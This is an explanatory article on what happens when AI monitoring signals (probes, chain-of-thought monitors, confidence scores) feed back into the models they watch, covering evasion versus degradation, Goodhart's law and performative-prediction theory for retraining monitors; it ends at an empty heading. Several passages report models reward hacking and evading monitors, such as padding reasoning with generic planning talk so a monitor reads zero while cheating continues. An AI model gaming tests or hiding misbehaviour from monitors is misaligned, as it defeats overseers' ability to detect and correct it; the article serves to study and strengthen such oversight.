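# When monitoring signals feed back into the AI systems they observe

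## What does it mean for a monitoring signal to feed back into the system?

In AI safety, a monitor is any procedure that scores a model's outputs, reasoning or internal activity for an unwanted property, such as dishonesty or cheating on a task. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use monitors because nobody can read everything the models write. A monitor whose scores are only logged does not change the model. But the scores often affect which answer a user sees, how developers train the model, which version they keep, or when somebody intervenes. Feedback is any such influence of the scores on the system's behaviour. It makes the score one of the causes of what it measures, and a low score can then have several explanations.

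### Three kinds of monitor

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce the next word. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations and returns a score for one property. If someone asks a chatbot for a program that breaks into a company's server, a probe can score the request while the model processes it, and the service can refuse if the score exceeds a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind probes that Google now runs to detect such requests. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies the activations at each word by a fixed set of weights and averages the results over the prompt. Probes add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Detecting these requests is hard because an attacker's request looks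 much like one from somebody defending their own network.

Many recent models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. A CoT monitor is a language model that reads another model's chain of thought and flags misbehaviour. A coding agent that has to make a failing test pass can fix the program or tamper with the test, and a reviewer may well miss the tampering in a change of thousands of lines. OpenAI found in 2025 that agents that cheated often wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning, which makes the cheating far easier to spot.

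A confidence signal is a number, stated by the model or computed from it, that should give the chance that its answer is right. For example, someone asks an assistant whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant produces an answer with 70% confidence. The app shows medical answers only above 90%, so it looks the matter up before replying. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that confidence detected false answers about as well as probes, or better, in every model above 410 million parameters. A probe still has one advantage, which is that it can raise a flag before the model has produced a word.

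OpenAI pointed out in a later article on chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring that how well monitoring works depends on the model as much as on the monitor. A more capable monitor makes better predictions, but some models reason in ways that are harder to follow than others. Feedback can therefore make a monitor ineffective by changing how the model reasons, even if the monitor stays the same.

### Recall, false-positive rate and AUROC

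At a given alarm threshold, a monitor's recall is the share of bad cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both, so neither rate means much alone. For example, a monitor that flags every case has perfect recall but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, leaves the threshold out. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, with ties counting half:

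AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of the bad case and S⁻ is the score of the good case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

But an operator has to pick a threshold, and even without feedback, a good AUROC does not guarantee a good alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested whether a probe could predict if an agent would carry out hostile instructions hidden in a tool result it had just read. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, yet at the threshold Gao had fixed beforehand for a 5% false-alarm budget, it caught none of the 38 bad cases. The sample is small, just short of the 40 bad cases Gao had required for a firm verdict. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per occasion or per task. If a harmless task has ten independent occasions for a false alarm, each with a 5% chance, about 40% of harmless tasks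 will set off at least one.

### Four routes of feedback

The mildest form of feedback uses the monitoring signal only to choose among outputs. A program may ask the model for several answers and keep the one with the lowest suspicion score, or block a flagged answer and ask again. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that retrying until no warning appears favours outputs that evade the monitor, even if the model never receives the verdict. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same, but the selection changes which outputs get through, and any misbehaviour that remains is the kind the monitor misses.

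Feedback through training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned the most reward, so developers can subtract a monitor's score from the reward. OpenAI did this to penalise "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought. With a probe, developers can also add the score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The optimiser can then calculate how to adjust each weight to lower the score, whereas a reward only rates the model's answers. In both cases, the weights shift towards whatever lowers the penalty most easily, which may be honest work or better-hidden misbehaviour.

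Experiments that use monitoring signals in training have had mixed results. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes training in which a probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, which training could not change, and learning the wanted behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that a model consistently learned to reward hack, or earn reward by a trick instead of by doing the task, even though it was penalised whenever a probe or a language-model judge fired.

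A developer can also keep the monitor out of training and use it to examine the finished model. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a model at several points. If an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training, changes something and tries again. The training recipe adapts to the audits even though no individual model does, so a model that finally passes after many rounds may still have a problem that the audits happen to miss. The essay estimates that with a full set of excellent audits, the loop might run thousands of times without much harm, but with two or three audits and bad luck, a handful of rounds could be enough to cause harm.

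The remaining route is action in deployment, where an alarm makes the service refuse a request, stop an agent or call a human reviewer. An attacker whose request is refused rewords it, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their techniques do not much reduce the success of attackers who keep adjusting. An agent blocked partway through a job may try to get around the block. The alarm can also prevent the event it predicted. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital model that marks a patient as likely to return soon after discharge. The hospital arranges follow-up care and the patient stays well, so the prediction looks like a false alarm in the record.

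### One count of alarms, three explanations

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are bad. Its recall is 90%, so it flags 180 of the bad ones. Its false-positive rate is 5%, so it also flags 40 of the 800 good ones, for a total of 220 flags. The developer then feeds the monitor's score back into the system by one of the four routes. In the next 1,000 outputs, the monitor flags only 67, about 70% fewer.

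At least three different states of affairs would produce exactly that number.

| | Before feedback | Improvement | Evasion | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 200 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Bad outputs flagged | 180 | 18 | 27 | about 13 |
| Good outputs flagged | 40 | 49 | 40 | about 54 |
| All flags | 220 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 13.5% | 6.7% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6.7% |
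| Bad outputs missed | 20 | 2 | 173 | about 187 |

Improvement means that the bad behaviour has become rarer while the monitor works as before. This is what everyone hoped for.

In evasion, the bad behaviour continues but scores below the old alarm threshold. The scores may still separate bad outputs from good ones. If the 173 missed outputs all score just below the threshold but higher than every unflagged good output, the AUROC is still about 0.95, and a slightly lower threshold would catch them.

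Degradation means that the monitor's scores separate good and bad behaviour less well than before, whatever the threshold. The table shows the extreme case, in which the monitor flags good and bad outputs at the same rate of 6.7%. A random sample of 67 outputs would contain just as many bad ones on average. If the two rates also match at every other threshold, the AUROC is 0.5 and changing the threshold will not help.

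The arithmetic shows why the count cannot settle the matter. With B bad outputs among 1,000, recall r and false-positive rate f, the number of flags is

flags = r × B + f × (1,000 − B)

That is one equation with three unknowns. Checking the flagged outputs by hand gives a second number, but it is misleading. Before feedback, 82% of the flags were correct. Afterwards, 27% are correct under improvement, 40% under evasion and 20% under degradation, so a team that judged its monitor by this share would prefer evasion to improvement. Checking the unflagged outputs is more informative. There are 933 of them in each case, and a random sample of 100 would probably contain no bad outputs under improvement, but 18 or 20 under the other two. To tell evasion from degradation, the team then has to look at the monitor's scores for outputs whose quality someone has established by other means.

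Real cases mix the three. Imagine that the service in the example discards every flagged output and tries again until one passes the monitor. Of 1,000 first attempts, 780 pass, and 20 of those are bad, so the share of bad outputs that reach users falls from 20% to 2.6%. This is a large improvement, but the same monitor, run again on the outputs that passed, would flag none of them, so its recall on the remaining bad ones is zero. The literature also uses the terms more loosely than the table does. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* applies "monitor evasion" to any learned way of responding that specifically lowers the monitor's accuracy, which includes much of what the table lists separately as degradation.

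Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, ran into the problem when they trained an eight-billion-parameter language model on small programming exercises. Each exercise had one test that counted towards the reward and others held back for checking, so the model could cheat by writing a program that just returned the answer to the rewarded test. They based their monitor on the idea that a cheating model settles on its answer early. The monitor cut the chain of thought short, made the model answer from there, and measured how often that early answer matched the final one. They then penalised the model for these matches during training.

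Zhou and Tao tried two versions of this monitor, with three runs of each that differed only in their random seed. In all six runs the median suspicion score ended at exactly zero. But on the held-back tests, the model cheated in 9% to 16% of outputs in three runs and in 88% to 94% in the other three. In those last three runs the model had learned to open with generic talk about planning, which pushed the early answer past the cut, and then to cheat as before. The penalty made a low score easy to reach, because it compared each answer only with other answers to the same exercise and set no absolute standard. Even so, the median score was the same in the runs with mild cheating and those with near-total cheating, and only a check outside the monitor revealed the difference.

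The same study shows that a low suspicion score doesn't always mean the model is evading the probe. In a third set of runs, the probe's score was practically zero while the model cheated in at least 95% of outputs. The score had been at zero since the first recorded training step, before the model could have learned to hide anything. The cause was a fault in the set-up. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the program code, but during training they read it after an extra question and answer later in the text.

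### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The idea is now called Goodhart's law.

Goodhart's law is a useful warning for monitors, but it doesn't specify how much optimization pressure a signal can withstand or how quickly it will fail. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that this depends on how the goal and the measurement error are distributed. The paper writes the measure as M = G + ξ, the true goal plus an error, and examines how closely M and G still correlate among the options with the highest M. For a monitor, G would be how well the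 model really behaves and M how clean its score looks. Suppose the overall correlation is 0.99. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, the correlation among the top options fades so slowly that, by the paper's rule of thumb, one could pick the best of some 50 billion options before the measure stopped being useful. If the error follows a power law, under which enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, the measure can start to fail when selection narrows to the top 14%, and narrower selection can harm the true goal.

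That result assumes that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and distinguishes four outcomes. The goal can reach its maximum while the measure stays informative, or reach it even though the measure stops being informative, which the paper calls benign. The goal can also stall below its maximum or fall to its minimum. In one of the paper's examples, the goal falls faster when extreme errors are less common, the reverse of the pattern for independent errors. The benign outcome is odd for anyone running a monitor because the signal stops being informative even though the behaviour has improved, much as it did for the service that retried until the monitor was silent.

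A signal can also fail without anyone gaming it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026), a survey of predictions that change what they predict, mentions a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that it jams. To predict how feedback will affect a particular monitor, a developer would need to know how the monitor's errors are distributed, including the rare large ones, and how they depend on the behaviour it scores. Few developers know this even before feedback starts. The two mathematical papers also treat optimisation as keeping the top scorers from a fixed range of options, but training can lead a model to produce outputs that no earlier sample contained, and nobody has measured the monitor's errors on those.

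## When does retraining a monitor on the behaviour it causes settle down?

When a monitor becomes less accurate, the usual remedy is to retrain it on newly labelled recent outputs. But if the monitor's scores affect the system, the new monitor will change the behaviour too, and its training data will soon be out of date. Retraining may continue for ever, or it may produce a monitor that needs no further change. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) worked out conditions under which retraining reaches such a monitor. They had banks and traffic forecasts in mind. For example, a lender who expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call predictions performative when they influence what they predict.

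### The distribution map

Let θ be a predictor's parameters, such as the weights of a probe. Let z be one case, consisting of the predictor's input features and the true outcome. Ordinary machine learning assumes that all cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the predictor. They use a function called the distribution map, which takes θ and gives D(θ), the distribution of cases that appear once the predictor is deployed.

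The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong predictor θ is on case z, for example as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The performative risk is then

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

This is the predictor's average error on the data that its own use produces. The θ appears twice because changing the predictor changes both its forecasts and the cases that test them.

Developers rarely know D. They see only samples from it, after deployment, and the natural response is to retrain on those. The formal name for this is repeated risk minimisation:

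θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ(t))

Each round of retraining consists of deploying predictor t, collecting the cases that follow, and fitting predictor t+1 to them. Each fit treats the last round's data as if they would stay the same under the new predictor.

A predictor is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about would leave it unchanged:

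θ_PS = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ_PS)

A stable predictor is the best one for the data it produces. Another predictor might still have a lower performative risk, which is a predictor's risk on the data that it would itself produce. The predictor with the lowest performative risk is called performatively optimal.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

The paper illustrates this with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The predictor forecasts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX, while the actual chance is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the bias that doesn't depend on the forecast, and ε is how strongly the coin depends on the forecast.

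Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and look at the cases with X = +1. Before anyone uses a forecast, θ is 0 and the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the first fit gives θ = 0.2 and a forecast of 70%. Using that forecast pushes the true chance up to 74%. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, which pushes the chance up to 74.8%, and so on. With squared error, the best fit is always the slope in the latest data, so

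θ(t+1) = μ + εθ(t)

The values run 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496. Their distance from the stable point, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, shrinks to a fifth each time. At that point, the forecast is 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time.

The forecast for this coin is self-fulfilling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review also titled *Performative Prediction*, count self-negating predictions as performative too. In the coin example, these correspond to a negative ε. With ε = −0.2, retraining gives 0.2, 0.16, 0.168, 0.1664. The values alternate above and below the limit but settle just as fast, at 0.2/1.2, or about 0.167.

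A stronger response can prevent retraining from settling. With ε = −1, the forecast θ = 0.2 cancels the bias. The predictor is then retrained on data with no bias and forecasts θ = 0, so the bias returns, and the forecasts keep alternating between 0.2 and 0. A stable point exists halfway between them, at 0.1, but retraining never reaches it.

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a more familiar example, a forecast of travel time on a road that drivers avoid when the forecast is bad. Suppose rain would add 30 minutes if the forecast ignored it, and each extra minute in the forecast keeps enough drivers away to cut the delay by half a minute. A forecast of 30 extra minutes then produces a delay of 15, a forecast of 15 produces 22.5, and repeated retraining approaches 20, where the forecast matches the delay. Monitors often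 behave like this forecast, since an alarm tends to make someone stop the behaviour or train it away.

### The convergence theorem

The general result depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the predictor:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between two sets of weights, and W₁ is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions. If each distribution is a heap of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to turn one heap into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. For the coin, the sensitivity is the absolute value of ε, |ε|.

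Strong convexity, γ, is the least curvature of the loss. On every case, the loss as a function of θ must curve upwards at least as much as a parabola with curvature γ:

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + slope at θ′ × (θ − θ′) + (γ/2) × ‖θ − θ′‖²

This gives the average loss a single lowest point, from which it rises in every direction. Smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss can change for each unit of change in θ, and also for each unit of change in the case z.

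Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable point, whatever predictor it starts from:

‖θ(t) − θ_PS‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ × ‖θ(0) − θ_PS‖

Retraining settles down when each round brings any two predictors closer together. Suppose two predictors are a distance r apart. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they bring about differ by at most εr. That difference changes the slope of the average loss by at most βεr. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most βεr/γ. So the two retrained predictors are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the old ones. If that factor is below 1, the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that there is exactly one stable point and that repeated retraining leads to it.

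Mathematicians call this a linear rate, meaning the remaining distance shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. In the coin example, β and γ are both 2, so the factor is 0.2 and three rounds cut the distance to less than a hundredth of its starting value. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction can take 44 rounds.

The paper also shows what can go wrong without each condition:

- If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, even a tiny ε can be too much. With a loss that is a straight line in θ, the best fit always lies at one end of the allowed range, and retraining jumps between −1 and 1.
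- If the loss has a kink, so that its slope changes abruptly, a small shift in the data can send the best fit a long way. The paper constructs a case that swings between two distant values for ever.
- If ε is too large, the predictor can chase its own effect. Let the outcome be 1 + εθ, with θ as the forecast and squared error as the loss. At ε = 1 every forecast is one too low, and no stable point exists. At ε = 2 there is one at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and runs away.

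Retraining can also fail to settle when a small change in the forecast causes a jump in the outcome. Suppose a monitor forecasts the share of bad outputs. When the forecast is at least one half, an operator steps in and prevents all of them. Otherwise, every output is bad. A forecast of 1 therefore leads to no bad outputs, so retraining changes the forecast to 0. Every output is then bad, and retraining changes the forecast back to 1. Perdomo and colleagues use the same arithmetic to show that a stable point need not exist.

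The theorem is a worst-case guarantee, so retraining can settle even when ε is too large for it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated 18,357 loan applicants who could alter three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. By the paper's figures, γ was about 0.054 and β was at least 2, so the limit on ε was below 0.03. Of the values of ε they tried, only 0.01 met the condition. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, later adapted the simulation so that three groups of applicants responded at different speeds. Retraining settled at both ε = 1 and ε = 25. The theorem can never cover either value, because β is never smaller than γ.

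### From loan applicants to AI models

When the theory is applied to AI monitoring, the monitor replaces the bank's predictor and the AI model replaces the loan applicants.

| In the theory | In AI monitoring |
|---|---|
| Predictor θ | The monitor, for example the weights of a probe |
| Case z | The activations or chain of thought behind one output, with the truth about whether the output was bad |
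| Distribution map D(θ) | The AI model's response: the outputs that appear once the monitor's scores feed back |
| Loss ℓ | The penalty for scoring a bad output low or a good one high |
| Sensitivity ε | How far the behaviour moves when the monitor changes a little |
| Retraining | Fitting the monitor again to labelled outputs of the changed system |
| Stable point | A monitor that such a refit would leave unchanged |

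Suppose a simple monitor gives great weight to the phrase "Let's hack" in a coding agent's reasoning. Developers penalise the agent for high scores, and the agent stops writing the phrase but keeps cheating. When they refit the monitor on the new reasoning, the phrase no longer predicts anything, so its weight drops to zero. According to the theory, the phrase should now return, because D depends only on the current monitor, and the next refit should give it weight again, as in the coin example with ε = −1.

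The translation fits best when the score only selects among outputs, because the AI model's weights then stay fixed and the same monitor and mix of requests always produce the same distribution of accepted outputs. It fits much less well when the score affects training.

### Who labels the new behaviour?

Every round of retraining needs the true outcomes for the new cases. A bank eventually learns whether its customers repaid, though Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this can take years. They add that nobody would need the classifier if there were a reliable automatic way to get the labels. Zhou and Tao could label their model's programs because they had held back some tests, but a developer has no such test for whether a chatbot's praise for an essay was sincere.

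Retraining a monitor on its own current verdicts reproduces those verdicts, so the monitor appears stable at once, however the AI model behaves. Checking only the flagged outputs by hand and counting the rest as good is hardly better. In the earlier example of evasion, 173 of the 200 bad outputs escaped the alarm. The new training data would label those 173 "good" and only the other 27 correctly. Retraining on such data may well converge, but to a monitor that predicts which label the procedure assigns rather than whether an output is bad.

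### A model that carries its history

Perdomo and colleagues require the distribution map to give the same distribution whenever the same predictor is deployed. An AI model in training violates this requirement because its weights carry the effects of every earlier monitor. Once the refitted monitor stops flagging "Let's hack", training no longer discourages the phrase, but it may not encourage it either, so whether the phrase comes back depends on how earlier rounds changed the model.

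A developer could restore the assumption by starting every round from the same saved copy of the AI model and training it against the new monitor. The result would depend only on the monitor, apart from random variation between runs. This requires a full training run each round, and Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated retraining feasible only where samples are easy to obtain.

Brown and colleagues build the memory into the theory instead. In their stateful version, the new distribution depends on the predictor and on the previous distribution. What settles is now a pair, consisting of a distribution that stays put under the predictor and a predictor that fits this distribution best. Their condition for convergence is

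ε × (1 + β/γ) < 1

where ε limits the response to a change in either the predictor or the previous distribution. This is stricter than before. Since β/γ is at least 1, ε has to be below one half even in the best case.

In one of their examples, the outcome is 1 plus ε times the previous outcome plus ε times the forecast, and the loss is squared error. With ε = 0.6, the old condition for convergence holds, but retraining never settles because each change in the predictor is 1.2 times as large as the one before. With ε = 0.4, the changes shrink by a fifth each time and the predictor settles at 5.

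Another option is to leave each predictor in place until the behaviour stops changing, and only then retrain. This can save retraining runs, although it may take longer overall. But it works only if behaviour settles under a fixed monitor, and when ε is 1 or above, the data can flip between two distributions even if the predictor stays the same.

In practice, nobody knows ε. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to verify that a fixed response function exists, let alone measure how sensitive it is. They advise treating their guarantees as conditional. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records a real distribution map, partly because testing many predictors on people is slow, expensive and possibly unethical. AI developers are better placed because they can train copies of one model against different monitors and compare how the copies behave.

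### Convexity, small steps and neural networks

Strong convexity and smoothness are conditions on the monitor's loss. The AI model enters the theorem only through D, so it can be a neural network without violating them. A monitor that is a linear probe can satisfy both. The logistic loss, the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier, becomes strongly convex once the developer adds a penalty on large weights, as Perdomo and colleagues did in their simulation. A CoT monitor is a large neural network, so its loss is not convex in its weights.

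Even for a linear probe, γ/β may be tiny, because large activations raise β and a weak penalty on the weights keeps γ low. A stronger penalty makes retraining steadier but the probe cruder. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that measuring the weights in other units leaves εβ/γ unchanged, so that does not help. The original paper's finite-sample guarantee is also of little use here, because the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of features, and activations can have thousands.

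Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid this exponential growth by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the predictor a little after each example. Their "greedy" version deploys the predictor after every adjustment, much as some developers update a probe after each step of the AI model's training. Their "lazy" version makes many adjustments between deployments. Both converge to the stable point if ε is below γ/β. In their experiments, the greedy version generally did better when the data responded weakly to the predictor, and the lazy version generally did better when the response was strong.

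For monitors that are neural networks, Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two ways to relax convexity. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel measure sensitivity by how much the predictor's outputs change, and they require a loss that is convex in those outputs, as common losses are. Li and Wai drop convexity altogether but prove less. Their method reaches a point where the slope of the average loss on the predictor's own data is close to zero, so small adjustments would bring little improvement, though a very different predictor might still do better.

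The survey also covers performative reinforcement learning, in which the rewards and the environment change in response to the policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Here it is natural to swap the roles and treat the AI model as the policy, with a reward that changes because developers keep refitting the monitor to the model's behaviour. The outcome would be stable if the model had nothing to gain from changing its behaviour under the monitor that this behaviour had led to. But the guarantees the survey describes are for environments with a table of separate states or a simple linear structure, and a language model that writes long texts has neither.

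### Settling without the conditions

The newest result needs no condition on the map. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out that acting on a threshold, as when a school helps every pupil below a cutoff, can make the map jump, so that no finite ε exists. They also cite a proof that finding a single stable predictor is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1, so nobody expects a fast general method. Their solution uses many predictors instead of one. The developer retrains on all the data so far, not just the latest batch, and then picks one of the past predictors at random for each prediction.

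This mixture provably becomes stable, in the sense that no single predictor would have a noticeably lower average error on the data the mixture brings about. With a strongly convex loss, the amount by which any single predictor could beat the mixture after T rounds shrinks roughly as log(T)/T. The proof uses methods from online learning whose total error is almost as low as that of the best fixed predictor in hindsight. Their guarantees hold even against an opponent who sees each predictor before choosing the data, so they also hold for a population that reacts to predictions.

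Retraining on old data as well as new can help a great deal. For the coin with ε = −1, retraining on only the latest batch makes θ alternate between 0.2 and 0. If the developer pools all batches in equal amounts, the successive fits are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and θ stays at the stable point. For the operator who steps in at one half, pooling brings the forecast to one half, which matches the average output. The forecast is still wrong in every round, because the outputs keep alternating between all bad and all good.

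Farina and Perdomo extend the proof to data that depend on the whole history of deployed predictors, so in principle it can still apply when the AI model's weights retain the effects of earlier monitors. The proof still requires the true labels, and the methods they list need a convex loss, which suits a linear probe better than a CoT monitor. The guarantee also compares predictors only on the data that the mixture produced. A different monitor might have led the AI model to behave quite differently, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

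## Can a monitor be stable and still be a poor one?

Retraining leads at best to a stable monitor, and another monitor might still have a lower performative risk. The lowest risk of all belongs to the performatively optimal predictor:

θ_PO = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ)

The optimal predictor's risk is never higher than a stable predictor's, but the optimum is harder to recognise. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that current data are enough to test whether a predictor is stable but provide no information about how another predictor would perform after deployment. They compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

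### The coin's best forecast

For the coin with μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, retraining settled at θ = 0.25. With the coin's response included, the average squared error is

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

Perdomo and colleagues calculate that the risk is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.333 here. The risk there is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 at the stable point.

The optimal forecast is wrong about the coin. When X = +1, it gives heads an 83.3% chance, but the coin lands heads only 76.7% of the time. Anyone who refitted the predictor on these data would lower the forecast at once. The exaggeration pays because squared error has two parts. If the forecast is f and the true chance is q, then

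average error = q(1 − q) + (q − f)²

The term q(1 − q) is the coin's unpredictability, which is greatest at even odds, and (q − f)² is the forecasting error. The stable predictor has an unpredictability of 0.1875 and no forecasting error. The optimal predictor exaggerates, which adds a forecasting error of 0.0044, but it also pushes the coin further from even odds and so cuts the unpredictability to 0.1789. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the current data well.

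If a stronger forecast of heads makes heads less likely, with ε = −0.2, the optimum is 0.143 and the stable point is 0.167. A strong forecast would push the coin back towards even odds, so the best predictor understates the chance of heads, forecasting 64.3% when the true chance is 67.1%. A monitor chosen for low performative risk could likewise understate a danger if its warnings made the outcome harder to predict.

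### Retraining towards the worst predictor

The coin's two solutions differ little in risk. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the difference can be arbitrarily large. In their example, each case is a single number z, which always equals εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ²

In this example, β = γ = 1, ε = 0.7, and θ lies between −1 and 1. The best fit to data with a given z is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.7. Starting from 1, θ falls to 0.7, 0.49, then 0.343, and approaches zero. The theorem guarantees this convergence because ε is below γ/β = 1.

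Putting z = 0.7θ into the loss gives the performative risk:

PR(θ) = (½ − 0.7)θ² = −0.2θ²

The performative risk is highest at θ = 0. Each refit is the best possible response to the last round's data, yet it raises the risk, from −0.2 to −0.098, −0.048 and then −0.024. If θ could range from −10 to 10, the final predictor's risk would be 20 units higher than the best one's.

The loss in this example doesn't measure forecasting error, because it rewards large values of θ and z with the same sign. Adding z²/2 turns it into ½(z − θ)², which is half the squared error. A term that depends only on the data doesn't affect retraining, so the refits stay the same and still lead to zero. But the performative risk is now 0.045θ², which makes zero the best predictor, whereas it was the worst under the original loss.

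Squared error can also have poor stable points. In another example from Miller and colleagues, the outcome averages 1 whatever the forecast, but its spread grows with the forecast. If the standard deviation equals the forecast, the stable forecast is 1. A forecast of ½ is too low on average, but it halves the risk because the outcome varies less.

### When stable and optimal predictors are close

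Perdomo and colleagues give a limit on the distance between the two:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_z ε/γ

Here L_z is the most the loss can change for each unit of change in a case z. Moving a distance r away from the stable predictor raises the loss on that predictor's own data by at least (γ/2)r², because of the curvature of the loss. The resulting change in the data can lower the loss by at most L_z εr. A better predictor can exist only where this decrease is at least as large as the increase, which means that r is at most 2L_z ε/γ.

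For the coin, the limit is 0.2 and the actual distance is 0.083. For the example that retrains to the worst predictor, the limit is 1.4, but no allowed value of θ is more than 1 away from zero, so the limit rules nothing out. This happens in that example whenever ε exceeds ½.

The value ½ is γ/(2β), half the threshold for convergence. Miller and colleagues show that it is also the threshold at which the performative risk can stop being convex. When the risk is convex, every local minimum is a global minimum, so a search that always moves downhill ends at the optimum. They prove convexity for ε up to γ/(2β) under a condition called mixture dominance. Under this condition, when the deployed predictor is partway between two others, the resulting data are on average no harder for any fixed predictor than a mixture of the data from those two in the same proportions.

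The coin meets the condition because its chance of heads changes linearly with θ. The case of the operator who prevents all bad outputs when the forecast is at least one half does not meet it. Forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8 lead to all-bad and all-good outputs, and the halfway forecast of 0.6 leads to all-good ones. The condition fails because a fixed forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.81 on all-good outputs but only 0.41 on an even mixture of all-bad and all-good outputs. Perdomo and colleagues show that this case has an optimum at exactly one half, even though it has no stable point. At that forecast the operator always steps in, so the best possible monitor always forecasts that half the outputs will be bad when none are.

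### Modelling the response first

A developer who wants the optimum must account for how the data will change. One way is to deploy slightly altered predictors, compare their risks and move in the better direction. For a predictor with d parameters, this method takes on the order of d²/Δ² samples to get within Δ of the lowest risk.

Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that needs only about d/Δ when the data have roughly as many dimensions as the predictor. They assume that each case is a base case plus a shift proportional to θ. In the first stage, the developer deploys random predictors, estimates the shift by least squares, and deploys a predictor with all weights at zero to collect base cases. In the second stage, the developer simulates the response to every candidate predictor and picks the one with the lowest simulated risk.

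In a test on the simulated loan applicants, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while the direct search had not fully converged after a million. When applicants responded weakly, both methods found clearly more accurate classifiers than retraining did. At ε = 100, far outside the range the theory covers, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, whereas retraining barely improved after 10,000 samples.

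The method depends on a model of the response, and that model will usually be wrong. Lin and Zrnic (2023), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, prove that the excess risk is at most twice the sum of two errors. The error from estimating the response with limited data shrinks as samples accumulate, but the error from assuming the wrong kind of response remains. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) bounds the distance between the chosen predictor and the true optimum. This distance vanishes if the family of modelled responses includes the true one.

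Modeling how forecasts affect outcomes can work better than retraining, even when the model is wrong. In one of Lin and Zrnic's examples, a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 + μθ + ηθ², where θ is the forecast, but the developer assumes the relationship is linear. With μ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, retraining settles at a forecast of 0.68 with a risk of 0.216. The linear model leads to a forecast of 0.81 with a risk of 0.205, much closer to the lowest possible risk of 0.200.

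For an AI model in training, testing each monitor requires a training run, so exploring all the weights of a probe could take thousands of runs. Developers could more easily vary a few settings, such as the size of the penalty. If the monitor's score is only used to select among outputs, developers need just one labelled collection of outputs to simulate which ones any monitor would let through.

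### Forecasts that pass every test

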